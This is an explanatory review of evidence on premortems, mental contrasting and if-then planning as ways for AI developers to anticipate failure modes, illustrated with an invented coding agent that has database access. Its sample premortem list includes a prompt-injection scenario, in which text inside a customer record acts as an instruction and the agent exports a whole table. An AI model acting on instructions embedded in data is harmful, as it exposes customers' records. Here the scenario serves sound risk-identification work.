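# Can structured obstacle-anticipation exercises improve how AI developers identify failure modes?

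## The three exercises and what each was designed to do

A failure mode is a specific way in which a system or plan can go wrong, such as "the nightly backup stops when the disk fills up, and nobody gets an alert." "The software is unreliable" is too vague to count. Engineers, surgeons and pilots try to write down failure modes before they happen, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now do the same before they release a model or connect it to something valuable.

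Engineers usually look for possible failures through hazard analysis, a slow process of going through a system part by part or step by step. Psychologists and management consultants have developed short exercises that take much less work, in which people picture what could stop a plan before they start on it. In mental contrasting, a person imagines a wish fulfilled and then the main obstacle in the way. In if-then planning, a person decides in advance what to do when a particular situation arises. In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has already failed and lists the reasons. All three get people thinking about obstacles, but their inventors had different aims, so they may not all help an AI team find failure modes.

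An invented example helps distinguish the three exercises. A software company is two weeks from releasing a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code on its own to finish a task. Customers will connect it to their databases to repair faulty records or move data to a new system. The agent can read everything in those databases but needs human approval to change anything. A release lead runs the project with a team of eight.

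### Mental contrasting

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen developed mental contrasting in the late 1990s as part of her fantasy realization theory, which dealt with daydreams rather than risk. Someone who only imagines a good future already gets some of the pleasure of it and feels no need to act, while someone who only broods on present troubles has nothing to aim at. Oettingen's idea was that if people picture the good future first and the present difficulty second, they see the difficulty as an obstacle and judge from experience whether they can overcome it. They then commit themselves and work hard if their chances look good, and let go of the goal if they look poor.

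So the claim is that mental contrasting ties effort to expected success. It is not a claim that effort goes up across the board.

The procedure for mental contrasting differs greatly from a search for failure modes. In the first of four experiments, Oettingen, Pak and Schnetter (2001), in *Self-Regulation of Goal Setting*, asked 136 female students at the Free University of Berlin to name their most important problem with another person and rate, from 1 to 7, how likely it was to end happily. Every student then listed four good things about a happy ending and four obstacles to it. After that, the three groups received different instructions. The mental-contrasting group wrote at length about two of the good things and two of the obstacles, alternating between them and starting with a good thing. A second group wrote only about the good things, and a third only about the obstacles. Finally,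 the researchers gave everyone eight unfinished sentences, four of which led naturally to a plan, and counted how many of those four each student chose to complete.

Among the contrasting students, planning rose with the expectation of success: the correlation was 0.44, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In both other groups it was zero. (The predicted slackening among students with poor hopes was too weak to count in this measure. It was clearer in the next experiment, on studying abroad, where contrasting students who thought the trip unlikely expected to be less disappointed if they never went.)

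Oettingen and her colleagues measured the students' commitment to a goal. They did not set out to show that mental contrasting helps people find more or better obstacles, and the experiment could not have shown this because all the students had listed their obstacles before the groups were treated differently. Oettingen and Reininger (2016) fairly call mental contrasting a self-regulation strategy of behaviour change.

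For the coding agent, the release lead might write down a wish (no customer loses data), the best thing about getting it (customers trust the agent with their hardest jobs) and an obstacle (late in the day, she approves the agent's requests without reading them). That obstacle is a real failure mode worth knowing about, but it is only one, and it concerns her own habits. This will usually be the case because trainers tell people to pick an obstacle within their own control, so a flaw in how the database grants permissions would be an odd answer.

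If the lead thinks that some data loss is bound to happen, Oettingen's theory predicts that mental contrasting will make her try *less* hard to prevent it. Giving up on a goal that seems out of reach is sensible when the goal is to ship by the end of the month, but not when it is to protect customers.

### If-then plans, and the combination

*If-then planning* (Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer, 2021) traces the if-then plan to a 1993 article by Peter Gollwitzer. The psychologists Kurt Lewin and Narziss Ach had earlier disagreed about what an intention is. Lewin thought it worked like a need, while Ach thought it worked like a link in memory between a situation and a response. Gollwitzer proposed that people form both kinds of intention. A goal intention has the form "I want to achieve X". An implementation intention, the technical name for an if-then plan, has the form "If I encounter situation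 Z, then I will perform behaviour Y". The "if" can be an opportunity or an obstacle, and the "then" can be an action, a feeling or a thought.

For the release lead, "I will be careful with approvals" is a goal intention. An if-then plan would be "If the agent asks to change a live customer database, then I will read the whole command aloud before I approve it."

Gollwitzer gives two reasons why the second wording should work better. Choosing the situation in advance keeps it active in memory, so the person notices it more readily. Linking it to a response makes the response close to automatic, so the person need not stop and deliberate. Gollwitzer and Oettingen review experiments on both effects in *Planning Promotes Goal Striving*. In one, people had to press a button when numbers appeared on a screen. Those who had made an if-then plan for the number 3 responded to it faster, even while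 they also worked on a demanding second task. That is encouraging for an engineer who has to react to an alarm while doing something else. A pooled analysis of 66 studies found almost no change in people's commitment to the goal or in their confidence that they could reach it, so the plans do not seem to work by strengthening resolve.

Another experiment in the same review suggests a risk in using if-then plans for safety. Participants listened to a story read aloud quickly and had to pick out five-letter words. Some made if-then plans for the two most common ones, "Laura" and "mouse". They did better on those two words but worse on all the other five-letter words. Spotting words in a story is very different from running a coding agent, but a team with a well-rehearsed plan for one failure may similarly be slower to notice a different one.

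An if-then plan also doesn't identify which situations to plan for. Researchers often supply them. In a British study that Bieleke and colleagues describe, 133 office workers who were supposed to exercise more received a printed sheet of obstacles and responses, and those in the planning groups drew lines from obstacles to responses. This can be a good way to change behaviour, but it doesn't help people discover obstacles, because the sheet already lists them.

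By 2009 Oettingen, Gollwitzer and their colleagues were teaching the two techniques together as mental contrasting with implementation intentions, or MCII. The public version is WOOP (wish, outcome, obstacle, plan). The techniques complement each other. If-then plans work poorly for people who do not care much about the goal, and mental contrasting is meant to make them care more. It also identifies a personal obstacle, which becomes the "if". The release lead would go through her wish, best outcome and obstacle as before, then finish with the plan, "If I notice that I am about to approve a request I have not read, then I will hand it to a colleague." This gives her a safeguard against one failure mode but adds nothing to the team's list of failure modes.

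### The premortem

Only the premortem began as a way to find problems. Gary Klein, an American psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions, invented it. Its exact date is uncertain, but it existed by 2003. The US National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem* summarises a full set of steps from a book Klein published that year, and McDermott (2023), who once worked for Klein, says the method is more than thirty years old. *Premortem Method of Risk Assessment*, on Klein's website, gives the date as 2007, which is when he published his much-cited magazine article.

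*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the basic form of the exercise. After the team hears the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes, everyone works alone, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally keep to themselves. They then take turns reading out one new reason each, starting with the project manager, until all the reasons have been recorded. Afterwards, the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

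Versions of the premortem differ enough that an experiment in which people only list reasons for two minutes is weak evidence about a procedure with repeated reviews. In the 2003 version, the leader looks into a crystal ball that shows a humiliating failure but not its cause, and people get three minutes to write down reasons. The team deals with the two or three worst items immediately, schedules another meeting for the rest, and reviews the list every three or four months. McDermott, who uses premortems at MITRE, a research organisation, allows two minutes for the reasons and another two for what each person could do to prevent a fiasco. She also tells people to go beyond answers like "budget" or "management".

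Two explanations of why a premortem should work run through all these accounts, and it pays to separate them.

One obstacle is social. People see the problem and say nothing. According to McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, a team is most harmonious when a project starts, so anyone who raises a difficulty then looks obstructive or disloyal. In the exercise, the leader declares the project dead, which makes finding fault the assignment, and people begin to compete at it. Klein demonstrated the silence at a class in 2022. He showed the participants an agenda with some odd features and asked for comments, but nobody spoke. When he then asked who had silently questioned it, McDermott recalls that "Hands shot up," including her own.

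The other explanation is about imagination. Someone who asks what *might* go wrong still half assumes that the plan will work, and Klein thinks this narrows the search. Someone who has to explain why it *did* go wrong needs a definite cause. Psychologists call this prospective hindsight, explaining a future event as though it had already happened. (Klein's article credits it with a 30% improvement in identifying reasons correctly, a misquotation of the experiment he cites.)

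Klein's best story supports the social explanation much more than the other one. In a premortem for a project to give military air-campaign planners advanced algorithms, a man who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers turned out to have a much faster shortcut already, which they had been reluctant to mention. People on the team therefore knew both the problem and the solution before the exercise began. This is only an anecdote from the method's inventor, with no comparison team. But if most of the benefit comes from cases like this, a premortem can bring out what someone on the team already suspects but can do very little about failure modes nobody has thought of, which may be the ones that matter for a new kind of AI system.

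Here is what the team of eight might write after the lead announces that, six months on, the coding agent has been a disaster:

- The test database and the live one had nearly the same name, and the agent deleted records from the live one.
- Text inside a customer's record worked as an instruction to the agent, which exported the whole table.
- The agent copied personal data into log files that contractors could read.
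- Nobody had ever tried to restore a backup.
- The engineer on duty saw the trouble but had no authority to switch the agent off.
- Sales had promised the date to a large customer, so the team skipped the last round of tests.

The lead's private obstacle, the unread approvals, could well turn up here too. But most of these come from people who know different parts of the system, rather than from her own admissions, and people leave out things like the last one for fear of being impolitic.

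### The rationalist versions

Both lines of work have reached the rationalist community, a loose group around the website LessWrong, many of whose members work on AI safety. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a technique called Murphyjitsu, which is roughly a premortem for one person with a stopping rule. According to CFAR's text, *Murphyjitsu*, you choose a goal and outline a concrete plan. You then imagine a message from the future saying that the plan failed, and notice how surprised you are. If you are not shocked, you explain what went wrong, add one action that would have prevented it, and imagine the failure again, repeating this until failure would shock you.

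Our release lead might imagine getting a message that the agent wiped a customer's data and find that she is not at all surprised. The reason that comes to mind is that two databases have similar names. She has one renamed and imagines the same message, but she is still not surprised, this time because of the backups. She then addresses the backups and repeats the exercise.

The text reports strong anecdotal support for the technique as a whole but no formal research, and it credits the technique's parts to Klein, to Oettingen and to the 1989 experiment on prospective hindsight. It also contains the best argument against relying on the stopping rule, which is that intuition gives confident answers even where a person has no relevant experience. Many drivers, for example, slam on the brakes the first time they skid on ice. A team releasing its first agent with access to customer databases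 also lacks relevant experience, so its members may stop being surprised by failure, or start being astonished by it, for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent.

LessWrong's *Trigger-Action Planning* correctly gives "implementation intentions" as an earlier name for CFAR's trigger-action plans. CFAR's instructors add that the trigger should be hard to miss, such as the feel of a door handle, and the action small enough to take no willpower. For the lead, the trigger could be the approval window opening, and the action could be taking her hand off the mouse.

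### What a study can measure

The company could measure at least five things to judge whether the premortem was worth the team's half hour, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the next.

The easiest measure is the number of failures listed. If the eight people in the premortem list 18 reasons and a similar team that simply discussed the risks lists 12, the premortem scores higher, but the extra six may be trivial or repeat the same worries in new words. So researchers often ask judges to rate the quality of the items, for instance how specific or plausible they are. This is better, but a plausible failure may never happen, and the judges may share the team's blind spots.

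A harder test is to compare the list with failures that actually occurred. Suppose the agent causes five incidents in its first year, and three of them were among the team's 18 items. The team predicted 60% of the actual failures, and about 17% of its items came true. Both figures are needed because a team can raise the first by listing everything it can think of.

Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, with 68 members in total, through premortems early in year-long projects. The teams averaged 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity, such as too many levels, was among the main reasons they gave, but surprisingly few teams then simplified their designs.

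The ultimate goal is fewer incidents later on, which is very hard to measure because serious incidents are rare. If one release in twenty leads to a serious incident and an exercise halves that rate, a standard calculation shows that a study would need about 900 releases with the exercise and 900 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No single company has that many comparable releases. Incident counts also rise when people look harder, so a team made more watchful by a premortem might report more incidents.

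Many studies instead measure how confident people feel, how committed they are to a goal or how hard they work, as Oettingen and colleagues did in Berlin. These results can be sound, but they don't show whether anyone found a failure mode.

### Effect sizes, publication bias and replication

An effect size, usually written d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If teams that do a premortem list 14 failures on average, teams that do not list 12, and the standard deviation is 4, then d is 2 divided by 4, or 0.5. A close relative, g, includes a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so Gollwitzer and Oettingen call the 0.65 from an early pooled analysis of if-then plans medium-to-large. Effect size does not measure how important the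 outcome is, so an exercise that gets people to eat more fruit and one that prevents data leaks could both have a d of 0.65.

Publication bias occurs when null results are published less often, which inflates the published effects. If forty laboratories test an exercise that does nothing, about two will find an effect by luck by the usual statistical standard, one of them in the hoped-for direction. If only that laboratory publishes, the literature consists of one success. The bias is milder when an exercise works a little, but studies that overestimate the effect by chance are still more likely to be published. Averaging them in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, preserves the error.

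A replication repeats an earlier study with new participants to see whether it gets the same result. The most informative replications are large, and the researchers publicly commit to their method and analysis before collecting data, which leaves them little room to search for a favorable result. When many small published studies find a big effect and one large replication of this kind finds a small one, the replication is usually more reliable.

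## Experiments on premortems

Researchers have run only about a dozen controlled experiments on the premortem. Most are small, and most measure how confident people feel about a plan. Only one compared teams' lists of possible failures with failures that had happened. Writers on the premortem most often cite as evidence a 1989 study of how people explain events, which did not test the premortem.

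### The 30% figure

*Back to the Future*, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, examined prospective hindsight. Looking back on an event differs from looking ahead to it in two ways: the event is over, and it certainly happened. Mitchell and her colleagues varied these separately. They set an event in the past for some participants and in the future for others, and presented it as either certain or merely possible.

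The time frame made little difference, but certainty had a large effect. People who treated the event as certain wrote longer explanations, and more of their reasons were "episodic", meaning specific actions and occurrences rather than ongoing conditions. A second experiment indicated that they were choosing a different kind of explanation, not just spending more time on the task.

If the release lead asks why the coding agent *might* delete a customer's records, "its permissions are too broad" is a good answer. If she says that it *has* deleted them, people need to explain how it happened, perhaps by saying that an engineer pasted the live database's password into the test settings. If the 1989 result carries over to premortems, the exercise depends on the leader stating the failure as a fact, and the crystal ball and the jump to six months from now add nothing.

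Jason Collins's *The premortem* correctly reports that people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. Collins compares this result with Klein's 2007 article, which restated it as a claim that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

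A team that lists thirteen reasons instead of ten has 30% more reasons, but not necessarily more real failure modes. If the same three real failure modes are on both lists, the share of reasons worth acting on drops from 30% to 23%. The three extra reasons could also be the best on the list, but Mitchell and her colleagues did not test this.

Other publications repeat Klein's version with changes. *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019) recommends premortems to people who build learning systems and repeats the 30% figure with the word "correctly". *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) has nearly the same passage without that word, though it still describes a gain in "ability". In *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health-care paper, the gain is in the "accuracy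 of identifying future outcomes", which would make prospective hindsight a forecasting method. The oddest version is in a management textbook chapter, *Perform a Project "Premortem" to Fix Problems Before They Happen*, which attributes the 30% gain to "imagining what could go wrong", although that is close to what the comparison group did in 1989.

The less famous result, about episodic reasons, matters more for finding failure modes. A failure mode has to be specific before anyone can fix it, and stating the failure as a fact seems to make people more specific. But the Friday-afternoon story, though more vivid than "somebody misconfigures the access settings", must be less probable, because it is only one of the many ways that could happen. A team that collects vivid stories still has to identify the general weakness behind each one.

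### Confidence and calibration

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested Klein's own method in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*. They gave 178 university students a plan for dealing with an outbreak of H1N1 flu. Four groups either did a premortem, criticised the plan generally, listed pros and cons, or listed only cons, while a baseline group did none of these. Confidence in the plan fell most after the premortem, by about twice as much as after either kind of list, according to Collins's summary. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group.

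The cons-only list is the most informative comparison because those students also wrote down only reasons against the plan. The main difference was that the premortem students took the failure as given. Veinott and her colleagues credit both this certainty and the exclusive attention to failure, and the twofold difference suggests that certainty accounts for a good part of the effect on confidence.

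Lowering people's confidence improves their calibration, the match between how sure they are and how often they turn out to be right, only if they were overconfident to begin with. If a team is 90% sure that each of ten releases will go well, and seven do, an exercise that lowers its confidence to 70% makes it better calibrated. If a second team starts out 70% sure and seven of its ten releases also go well, the same 20-point drop leaves it at 50%, which is too pessimistic. A researcher who measures only the drop would count the exercise as a success for both teams.

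Nobody carried out the students' flu plan, so there is no way to know how confident they should have been.

An experiment on something else shows what it takes to measure this properly. Koellinger and Treffers (2015), in *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure*, gave people a general-knowledge quiz and compared how well they thought they had done with their actual scores. People in their ordinary mood judged themselves accurately. An unexpected gift made others overconfident, unless the researchers also asked them to think about their mood and whether its cause had anything to do with the quiz. An exercise that pushed everyone's confidence down would have helped the people with the gift and harmed the people in an ordinary mood. (Koellinger and Treffers also looked for evidence that the premortem cures overconfidence. They found none, though they thought it might in principle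 dampen excessive optimism.)

A premortem asks people to explain a failure, which could lower their confidence in a good plan as much as in a bad one, because explaining an event makes it seem more likely. In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross and colleagues had people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and then explain why a patient might later have done a particular thing, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. The participants knew the event was hypothetical, but they still thought it more likely after explaining it. Psychologists call this the explanation bias, and later experiments reproduced it with elections and sporting events.

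If that is what happens, explaining a success should have the opposite effect. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott tested both in *Premortem* (2020). They told 53 students to imagine an email from their university's computing service saying that there may have been a security breach and that they had five days to change their passwords or lose access to the network. One group imagined that this plan had failed completely and gave reasons. Another imagined that it had succeeded completely and gave reasons, an exercise the researchers call a promortem. A third did an unrelated task. Everyone rated their confidence in the plan from 0 to 100 before and after the tasks.

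Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two, with an effect size of 0.81, and only the premortem group differed from the control. This supported the failure half of the prediction, but the experiment detected no effect for the success half. With about 18 people in each group, it was likely to detect only very large effects, and 0.81 is probably an overestimate for the same reason. In a second experiment, 43 students did the premortem either alone or with a group discussion. The two versions did not differ measurably in their effect on confidence.

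Keysor and colleagues analysed ratings of confidence and of how well people understood the plan, but left analysis of the reasons and solutions people gave to future studies. Their results therefore don't support their conclusion that a small change in procedure "led to better idea generation".

A useful exercise would reduce confidence in bad plans more than in good ones. A simple experiment could test this by giving half the participants a sound plan and the other half the same plan with a serious flaw added, then checking whether the premortem widens the gap in confidence between the two groups. The flu and password experiments each used a single plan, so neither could test for this difference.

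### The largest experiments

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2022) provides by far the most data on premortems. It reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. The preregistered studies are the only premortem experiments discussed here in which the researchers are known to have committed to their analysis in advance.

Participants worked alone and considered their own prospects. In the first study, 937 people predicted the results of the NBA basketball playoffs. In the second, 708 made fantasy football predictions, and in the third, 615 set themselves a health goal. In the pilot, 85 people solved anagrams. Everyone except the health group earned money based on their performance. After making a prediction or setting a goal, some participants imagined a bad outcome and gave at least two reasons for it. Others did the same for a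 good outcome (a "preparade") or for an outcome that the researchers did not describe as good or bad (a "preflection"), and the rest did no exercise. Participants then had a chance to improve their results, for instance by doing research or changing a prediction.

The premortem lowered confidence, most clearly when compared with imagining success. The smaller experiments found the same, which makes this the best-supported effect of a premortem. People who imagined failing also attributed the outcome more to things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, than people who imagined succeeding did. Gandhi and her colleagues see this as a self-serving tendency to credit success to skill and blame failure on circumstances.

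They count blaming outside causes as a harm, and for someone with a health goal it may well be, since a person who blames the weather for a missed run has no reason to buy a raincoat. It is less clearly a fault for a team looking for failure modes. Many of the things that could go wrong with the coding agent are outside the team's control, including instructions that strangers may hide in a customer's records, and a premortem should bring those up. Blaming outside causes becomes a problem if the team lists customers' mistakes instead of its own, such as skipping the last round of tests. There is also no right answer to compare people's explanations with. Basketball playoffs depend a good deal on luck, so the people who imagined success may have been the ones with the distorted view.

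Their third result, the most discouraging for anyone planning a release, is that the exercises made people less confident but no more likely to act to improve their results, even with money at stake in two of the three main studies. Lower confidence is supposed to matter because worried people check things. Most of these participants were online workers with a short task, and a team with a release date and a manager asking questions may behave differently. Still, the result fits what Roose and colleagues saw among game developers, who seldom acted on their worries about complexity.

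### Worst cases and obstacle courses

A premortem looks good next to a filler task because the control group has not thought about failure at all. Companies that already hold some sort of risk meeting need a tougher comparison, one that shows what assuming failure adds to simply asking for the worst case.

In a 2017 thesis, one of Veinott's master's students at Michigan Technological University compared the premortem with imagining a worst-case scenario. In one experiment, 72 members of university organisations used one of the two methods to evaluate their own group's plan for an engineering task. The methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons or solutions people produced. In another experiment, 82 people, working alone or in groups, evaluated a complicated plan that was new to them. The premortem yielded more reasons than the worst-case method, and groups produced more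 solutions than individuals.

With about 36 people on each side, the first of these experiments had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of roughly 0.67 or larger, so it could easily have missed a small advantage for the premortem. The plan may also have mattered. People who helped write a plan may already have its weak points in mind, so the wording of the question may make little difference. People given an unfamiliar plan have to imagine how it could fail, and assuming that it has failed may help them do so. This explanation is a guess, since the two experiments also differed in other ways. If it is right, premortems may help a team that is releasing its first agent.

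In both experiments, premortems and worst-case thinking led people to different kinds of reasons, a difference that counting the reasons doesn't show. A team that spends ten minutes on each method might therefore identify a wider range of problems than one that spends twenty minutes on either alone. Nobody seems to have tested the combination.

A known weakness of worst-case thinking is that people don't make the case bad enough. In a 1994 experiment, Roger Buehler and colleagues asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. Their average answer was 48.6 days, but they took an average of 55.5. (Some may have understood the question as "if things go badly" rather than as the worst conceivable case, in which the thesis never gets finished.) Premortem instructions avoid this problem because the leader declares a disaster at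 the start, so nobody has to decide how bad things could get.

The thesis also contains the only experiment in which people carried out their plans and researchers counted the mistakes. Small teams of army cadets attempted six field challenges under time pressure. Each team evaluated its plan with a shortened premortem for half of the challenges and in its usual way for the other half. *Premortem light* (2016), a talk about this field test, reports results for 48 cadets. With the premortem, they made better plans and fewer errors, were less inclined to stick with an approach that was not working (fixation), and took no longer to complete the course. The thesis reports similar results for 52 cadets, with fewer fouls and less fixation.

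A safety team would hope for this result, fewer errors without taking more time. The comparison was also fair, because the cadets' usual routine already included a look at the plan. But 50 cadets make only about a dozen small teams, and an observer has to judge fixation, which could introduce bias if the observer knows which method a team has just used. The cadets also found out within minutes whether a plan worked. A team that connects an agent to customers' databases may wait months for the failure that matters, and that failure may be very different from a foul on an obstacle course.

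### The torpedo experiment

The experiment that comes closest to answering the question about failure modes is in *How to catch a black swan* (Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, 2016). The researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Some teams received training in brainstorming and the others in the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to identify risks in the same plan to upgrade a torpedo and recommend changes to it. The existing torpedo exploded on impact, and the upgrade would add a proximity fuse, which sets off the explosive when the target is close enough.

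The plan came from a real project, and the researchers knew what had gone wrong with it. They called the failures that the project had missed "black swans", after the popular term for catastrophes that are very hard to predict.

A panel of senior faculty members scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. They rated every risk for creativity and plausibility, and a risk had to score above 70 on both to count as a "quality" risk. They similarly rated the recommended changes for creativity and usefulness, and checked which of the teams' risks matched the black swans. Collins reports that the premortem teams found significantly more quality risks, proposed better changes, and were more successful at spotting the black swans. Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2018), likewise reports that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests.

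The black-swan comparison is the important one. Plausibility ratings are particularly unsuited to real black swans, which tend to sound far-fetched beforehand to expert panels as well as to the teams. Using a known failure removes most of that judgement. The torpedo's problem was already established, so the panel only had to decide whether a team had written it down.

So the premortem has one result in its favour of the right kind. How much weight can it bear?

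The experiment provides weaker evidence than its 101 participants suggest. Each team produced one list, so the sample of lists is only as large as the number of teams, somewhere between 17 and 25. With ten teams on each side, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the effect size is about 1.3 or more, which is very large for psychology. The effect may be real, but a study this small has probably overstated it. All the teams also worked on the same torpedo case. Its failures may have been of a kind that premortems are good at identifying, and some of the engineers may have known the story. A general answer would require testing ten or twenty past projects with different sorts of failure.

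The black-swan score also doesn't count false alarms. The quality ratings partly make up for this, but it would help to know what share of each team's list was worth including.

Using brainstorming as the comparison raises a different problem, because it differs from a premortem in more than one way. Traditional brainstorming forbids criticism, which is awkward when the task is to find fault with a plan. And in a premortem as Klein describes it, everyone writes alone before anyone speaks. Keysor and colleagues cite a 1991 meta-analysis in which groups that brainstormed together came up with fewer distinct ideas than the same people did separately. The premortem teams may therefore have done better because they assumed failure, because they were allowed to criticise, or because they wrote before talking. Gallop and colleagues favour something like the second explanation. They think the premortem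 overcame "deliberate ignorance", in which people avoid knowing what they would rather not know, and made room for differing views. Testing these explanations would require comparing premortem teams with teams that write down risks alone, are free to criticise, and are *not* told that the project has failed. If those teams did equally well, a company could leave out the imagined failure.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the torpedo experiment, and no premortem experiment from 2021 to 2026 seems to have scored people's lists against known failures. The main new studies from those years, by Gandhi and colleagues, concern confidence and blame. *Tackling upcoming projects*, a 2023 experiment, tested the event preview, a related exercise in which a team pictures a coming event and the outcomes it wants. The event preview draws more on mental contrasting than on the premortem.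 The rest of the recent literature is mostly records of workplace premortems and prompts that put the premortem question to AI models.

An AI company could repeat Gallop's experiment fairly easily. It would need a few past releases that went wrong in ways few people remember, the documents as they stood the day before each release, and staff who had not worked on those releases.

### Missing branches

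People are bad at judging when a list of possible problems is long enough. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied diagrams that engineers use to sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full version of their diagram, which showed why a car might not start, had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". People estimated how many out of 100 failures to start belonged to each branch.

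Other participants saw a pruned tree. The researchers had removed the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, so those failures now belonged under "all other problems". Judging by the estimates for the full tree, participants should have put that branch at about 47%, but they put it at 14%. This was higher than the 8% it received in the full tree, so they had noticed that something was missing. However, they moved only a small part of the missing share to "all other problems" and spread the rest over the other branches they could see. Experienced garage mechanics made the same mistake.

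These people knew that cars have ignition systems, as any driver does, but the diagram looked complete, so they did not look for what was missing.

A premortem ends with the same sort of list on a whiteboard. The eight people on the coding-agent team read over their 18 reasons, sort them into themes and feel that they have covered the problem. If nobody in the room knows how the agent behaves when two customers share an account, for example, the list will leave that out, and the fault-tree result suggests that the gap will not bother them much. Assuming failure might make people search harder before they write the list, but it does not make the list look any less complete afterwards.

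How problems are grouped also affects how important they seem. When Fischhoff and his colleagues split one branch into two, people judged the pair more important than the single branch had been. A team that lists database permissions as one item and staffing problems as four may worry mostly about staffing simply because of the grouping.

There is some evidence that requiring people to list many possible causes of failure can backfire. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, asked 227 psychology students about a real exam, either four weeks before it, a few minutes before it or just after they had received their grades. Before answering, some students listed either 3 or 12 things that could lead them to do badly, and others listed 3 or 12 things that could lead them to do well. A control group listed nothing.

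Students could easily list three reasons, but those asked for twelve found it hard and on average stopped at about ten. They seem to have inferred from this difficulty that failure was unlikely. Minutes before the exam, students who had listed nothing rated their chances of success at 7.0 on an 11-point scale. Those asked to name 12 ways to fail rated theirs at 8.0, nearly the same as students who had named 3 ways to succeed.

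The students' study plans are more informative because the researchers could compare them with actual results. Four weeks ahead, the control group expected on average to finish 4.4 days before the exam, on a measure that also included planned study time. Students questioned at the exam reported an average of 0.3. Those who had listed 3 ways to fail predicted 1.1, much closer to the actual result, while those who had listed 12 predicted 4.5, about the same as the control group.

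That would be an important warning if the data were sound, but there is reason to doubt them. Lawrence Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after another psychologist, Uri Simonsohn, found odd statistical patterns in his work. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* covers the retractions that followed, including that of a paper on the same subject, the feeling of ease in judgments of the past. *Psychological Science*, which published the exam study, retracted a different paper of his. In *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist who audits his field's statistics, examines nine effects from Sanna's other articles on ease of thinking. He reports that all nine were larger than one standard deviation, far above what other laboratories find, and that nobody has credibly replicated them. He advises leaving Sanna's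 articles out of future meta-analyses.

Norbert Schwarz, who developed the theory behind the exam study, disagrees with Schimmack. In a reply, he writes that many other experiments show the same pattern, that the theory predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, and that he has no reason to expect replications of the joint hindsight experiments to fail. He adds that he was not present when Sanna ran them. The general effect may well be real but smaller than reported. Apart from Sanna's own data, there is very little evidence for the specific claim that a long list of ways to fail restores people's optimism.

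Even if the claim is true, it concerns how people feel after making a list. The difficulty of thinking of ten reasons doesn't hurt a team that then works through them one by one. But it could mislead one that struggles to think of the last few and then judges by general impression whether the release is safe. Klein's instructions happen to avoid most of this problem because they give people a few minutes and no quota. A release lead who wants a longer list can ask more people for three reasons each.

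## Experiments on mental contrasting and if-then plans

Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on if-then plans but only about a dozen on the premortem. We learn less about failure modes from the if-then experiments, because the researchers rarely asked participants what could go wrong. They mostly checked whether people did what they had set out to do, such as exercising more or finishing a course. A few studies are closer to the work of a release team, with groups solving puzzles together, pooling facts that only one member knows, or deciding whether to give up on a failing project.

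### What the meta-analyses measured

*Implementation intentions and goal achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 94 tests of if-then plans, some in laboratories and some in daily life, for goals concerning achievement, health and relationships. People who made a plan did better at reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations, which is the most quoted figure. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.6 to 0.7. This interval is narrow, but it does not account for publication bias, and the 0.65 is not corrected for it either.

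Nearly two decades later, *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) pooled 642 tests and reported effects on behaviour, thoughts and feelings ranging from d = 0.27 to d = 0.66. The abstract gives no figure corrected for publication bias. Effects were larger when plans had the full if-then form, when people badly wanted to reach the goal, and when they rehearsed the plan. So the release lead should write out her plan for reading the agent's commands and practise it.

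An if-then plan starts from a situation that somebody has already named, so its effect on thoughts may not help a team find new failure modes.

The effects measured for mental contrasting are smaller. Cross and Sheffield (2019), in *Mental contrasting for health behaviour change*, pooled studies with 1,528 people and found a g of 0.28 up to four weeks after the exercise and 0.38 at up to three months, though only five studies followed people for that long. Seven studies that added if-then plans also averaged 0.28, so the plans brought no visible gain. All the outcomes concerned health. Cross and Sheffield call their g "adjusted", which normally means corrected for small samples, not for publication bias.

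*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) pooled 24 effects of using the two techniques together, on all kinds of goals. It excluded experiments that took place only in a laboratory. The average effect size was g = 0.336.

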